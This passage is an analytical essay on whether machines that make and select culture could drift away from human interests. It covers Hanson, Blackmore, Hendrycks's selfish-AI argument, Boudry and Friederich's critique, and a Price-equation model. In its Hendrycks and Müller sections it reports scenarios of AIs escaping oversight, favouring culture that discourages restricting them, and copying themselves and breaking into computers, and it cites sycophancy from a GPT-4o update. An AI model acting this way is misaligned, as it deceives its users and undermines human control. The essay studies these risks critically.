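People also protect themselves by noticing what hurts them and giving it up. This can work much faster than waiting for harmful culture to ruin its followers, but people have to recognize the cause and make the choice themselves. Machines that carry harmful culture make it less likely to die out with its followers, and machines that select culture leave less of the choice to people.

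### Hanson's cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson thinks selection had stopped protecting culture well before chatbots existed. In *Our Big Oops*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures gave way to a few hundred national ones, and then to a single elite culture spanning the world. Cultures now hardly ever die because of health, wealth and peace, and societies admire activists who change norms for reasons mostly unrelated to survival. Hanson calls the result cultural drift, though it includes deliberate changes as well as random ones. He says the main selection pressure left is differences in birth rates between cultures, which take centuries to have much effect.

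Hanson's claim is about shared norms, not songs or technology. One person can try out a new song, but a norm about marriage or status is hard to try unless one's friends and neighbours share it. He therefore thinks that such norms improve mainly when whole societies compete. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* traces this view to his analogy with biology, where he thinks evolution between species matters more than evolution within them. Most biologists would say that selection within species does more to produce adaptations, so the analogy is a weak point. But in simulations by Zhong and colleagues, boundaries between groups helped the better way of using AI to spread, which gives some independent support to the idea that separate cultures are valuable.

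In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that owners could copy human-level digital minds faster than the economy grows, so wages would fall to subsistence level unless regulation prevented it. Digital minds' cultures would then fail if they wasted resources, as human cultures did centuries ago, and selection would be strong again. Cultural variety could rise or fall. Cultural drift would continue if people forced AIs to follow human culture, which Hanson considers a neglected downside of AI safety.

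Overcoming Bias' *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* is more hopeful, because people seem more willing to let capitalism govern AIs than to let it govern themselves. The solution could fail if people love AIs enough to shield them from markets or fear them enough to tie them to human values. A reader asked in reply why anyone would want "more adaptive" AI cultures, since the obvious adaptation would be to leave people out.

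Hanson's remedy is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Both expect competition among machines to shape culture strongly, but Hanson is willing to accept digital minds whose values change about as much as human values would have changed anyway. A culture can be good at surviving without being good for the people alive now, and Hanson's posts don't explain why it would be both. Survival and benefit to people can already conflict, as with birth control, which Blackmore describes as working against the interests of human genes. Hanson treats falling fertility as a sign that culture is failing, while many people who choose small families would say that culture is serving them well.

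### Blackmore's machine replicators

The third step, that machines can take over the work of carrying culture, predates chatbots. Blackmore argued in *Temes* (2010) that machines were beginning to host a new replicator, her term for information that gets copied. Genes were the first. Early humans created the second when they began to imitate each other. This was the meme, Richard Dawkins's word for whatever people copy by imitation. The third is the teme, which Blackmore defines as "information copied, varied and selected by machine".

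In her view, genes built human bodies, which became able to copy memes. In the same way, people built computers to store and spread memes, and the computers are becoming able to copy, vary and select information themselves. In 2010 she granted that people still did most of the varying and selecting, but she saw early signs of change in search engines, automatically generated spam sites, and viruses whose makers had abandoned them. In her view, people might end up as little more than energy suppliers, like mitochondria, the parts of our cells that descend from free-living organisms.

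Some readers asked whether temes were just memes in a new medium. Blackmore answered that digital storage alone isn't enough, and that a new kind of evolution begins only when machines carry out all three processes of copying, varying and selecting. Machines now do each of these in some settings, as when one model rewrites a product description and another recommends it. But a person usually still writes, chooses or pays at some point.

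A deeper objection is that culture may not contain replicators at all. Evolving Thoughts' *Dreams of memes and replicator machines* (2009) called an earlier version of Blackmore's argument "handwaving" for this reason. Machine-made text makes the problem worse, because it often isn't a copy of any identifiable earlier text. The objection undermines the claim that a new form of evolving entity has appeared, but not the worry about human interests. The calculation about the harmful habit requires only that some variants become more common than others, and would still work if each copy differed a little from the last.

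### Who pays and who chooses

The most direct reply to the fourth step is that most selection still depends on human attention and money. Advertisers want people to see their ads, and a bot's stream is worthless once the platform detects it. AI-generated tracks make up a much smaller share of Deezer's streams than of its new uploads. As long as producers need human customers, they have a reason to make things people will accept.

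But the person who pays may not be the one who chooses, as when someone gives a shopping agent $100 and lets it pick the groceries. People can also spend money or attention on things that are not good for them, such as political posts they would rather not see. And the reply assumes that people keep most of the money. If machines did most paid work, more income would go to their owners, and culture made for sale would follow the tastes of fewer people. Kulveit and colleagues discuss culture and the economy together partly because losing influence in one can weaken people's position in the other.

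Institutions, labels and taste can also select against what machines favour. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, arXiv limits submissions, and researchers seem to have dropped "delve" once it became associated with chatbots. These cases show that people can respond quickly when they notice a change. But labels work only if someone can tell which works are machine-made, and taste has an effect only where people still look at the content. Institutions also need people to run them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect pressure to automate governance as well.

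*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such accounts for assuming that technical progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. The fourth step does require machines to keep getting better at cultural work, or at least cheaper, and people to keep handing over that work after they see the results. A society could stop halfway, with machines writing most advertisements while people still choose its schoolbooks.

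### Hendrycks's selfish machines

Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on the machines having harmful traits of their own, but Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that they probably will have such traits. AI systems are themselves variants, which companies copy, modify or abandon. Hendrycks reasons that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and tends to produce selfish behaviour, so the most influential AIs will probably be selfish.

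*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses "selfish" for traits that expand AIs' influence at humans' expense. A machine can have such traits without wanting anything. For example, an AI that helps researchers build smarter successors that are harder to understand would count as selfish, because people would have less control over those successors.

Hendrycks compares an AI told never to break the law with one told not to get caught. The second has more options, so it should outcompete the first even if it rarely breaks the law, and rival companies will copy it. As people see fewer mistakes, they check less and delegate more. AIs might eventually design their successors, and new generations could follow each other within minutes. If such systems also chose what people read, they could favour culture that made people less likely to restrict them.

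The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. His definition requires only that AIs vary, that some do better than others, and that successors inherit their predecessors' traits. Dog breeding also meets these conditions, yet it has produced many gentle, obedient dogs. Only blind selection, in which no one chooses the traits, reliably favours selfishness. The outcome therefore depends on who controls reproduction, and GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild.

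Boudry and Friederich also deny that market competition alone makes selection blind. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers, regulators and courts punish failures. Similarly, where people consciously revise their laws, languages and traditions, Boudry and Friederich expect human intentions to explain more than any tendency of ideas to spread for their own benefit.

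They accept that AIs could become dangerous if they escaped human control and reproduced on their own, and that breeders can deliberately produce harmful traits, as with fighting dogs. Breeders can also get traits they don't want. OpenAI controlled every step of the GPT-4o update, and the update still made the model sycophantic. An air crash is obvious and investigators can usually find its cause, but it would be much harder to prove that any one product had gradually made a generation lonelier or less curious. Deliberate design therefore shows that selection need not be blind, but it doesn't ensure that developers select for what is good for people in the long run.

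Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Boudry welcomes the distinction in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) but thinks the ecosystem scenario is further off than they suggest.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) say in *Reply to Boudry* that even breeding can go wrong, because developers judge complex systems by their behaviour and may miss rare failures. For example, 10,000 tests would have a 99% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in a million uses, but a billion uses would produce about 1,000 such failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions and broke into other computers to do so. They acknowledge that this behaviour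 did not evolve. The experiments show that some systems can copy themselves, which the ecosystem scenario requires, but not that the copies would survive outside a laboratory or compete for many generations.

### Whether people are easy to fool

Even if machines produced a lot of harmful culture, people might reject it. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are much less gullible than is commonly assumed. They check claims against what they already believe and consider whether to trust the source, which is why most attempts at mass persuasion have little effect. His research suggests that misinformation is barely a problem today. 80,000 Hours interviewed him after a World Economic Forum survey of 1,400 experts and leaders ranked it as the greatest global risk of the next two years.

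For *People believe misinformation is a threat because they assume others are gullible*, Altay and Acerbi (2024) surveyed 600 people in the UK and 601 in the US. The best predictor of how dangerous someone thought misinformation was was the belief that other people are easily misled. This helps explain why fear of misinformation is popular, though the fear could still be correct.

Mercier's reply works better against the idea that machines will make people believe anything than against slow changes in taste and habit. Someone can prefer an AI companion to her friends without believing anything false. Biased writing assistants have also shifted people's opinions without most of them noticing, at least in the short term. And people can't be sceptical of what they never see. If an AI agent rejects nine job applicants and shows an employer the tenth, the employer can judge only that one.

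### Three regimes of selection

The argument's predictions depend on who selects and for whom. Let w be a variant's fitness and z be how much it benefits people in the long run. By the Price equation, selection raises the average of z if Cov(w, z) is positive and lowers it if Cov(w, z) is negative.

| Regime | What should spread | What would count against the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Humans select | Content with immediate appeal, and useful content if people soon find out whether it works | People try machine-written recipes and share the failures as often as the successes |
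| Machines select for humans | Content with features that machines reward, whether or not people benefit | Sellers tune their listings to shopping agents for a year, the agents get no feedback from buyers, and buyers stay just as satisfied |
| Machines select for machines | Content that is cheap for agents to process or makes them repeat it, even if people can't use it | Agents with limited computing power copy each other's texts for many rounds, and the texts stay as useful to people as those in a group where people choose |

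When people select, a variant's fitness depends on how much it appeals to them at the time. A cook soon learns whether a recipe works, so for recipes the covariance between fitness and benefit to people should be positive. It will be weaker or negative for content that feels good now and does harm later. Cheap machine production gives people more variants to choose from, which should strengthen both effects.

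When machines select on people's behalf, a variant's fitness depends on the machine's score. If the score has a correlation of 0.8 with benefit to people, the best-scoring of 100 variants is about 2.5 standard deviations above average on the score and 2.0 on benefit. With a correlation of 0.2, it is only 0.5 above average on benefit. So selection on a weakly correlated score can still help people somewhat, and it becomes harmful only if the correlation is negative. But producers will look for ways to raise the score that don't help anyone, and the correlation should fall unless people's later experience is used to correct the machine. The models that preferred GPT-4's product descriptions when people did not may be an early example, though those people judged the descriptions without using the products.

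When machines select for machines, with no person judging or paying for the result, benefit to people has no direct effect on fitness. If providing that benefit takes no extra resources, its covariance with fitness is zero, and selection neither preserves nor removes it. The covariance is negative if the benefit does take extra resources. For example, an explanation that a person can follow may take more words than a code that two agents share, so agents with limited computing power would gain by using the code. Benefit to people could therefore be lost, but selection would favour content that harms them only if the harm itself helped the content spread, for example by stopping people from deleting it.

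Attraction could prevent even neglect. Models learn from human writing and are then trained to be polite and helpful, so they may turn each other's messages back into readable prose. In the headline example, machine rewriting reduced anger even though readers favoured angry headlines. Rewriting could similarly keep agents' texts useful to people even if selection worked against usefulness. If the texts stayed useful, researchers could test whether attraction was responsible by running the same agents in transmission chains without selection. If the texts stayed useful there too, developers might be able to keep machine culture readable through training, at least while they still controlled how the next models learn.

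Real systems will often mix the three regimes. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have measurable criteria for deciding when an AI system has become able to evolve. They would assess both the model and the system around it. For culture, a comparable measure would be the share of copies made without any person choosing them. That share could be high on a forum for agents and low in a bookshop, even if the same model had written much of the text in both.
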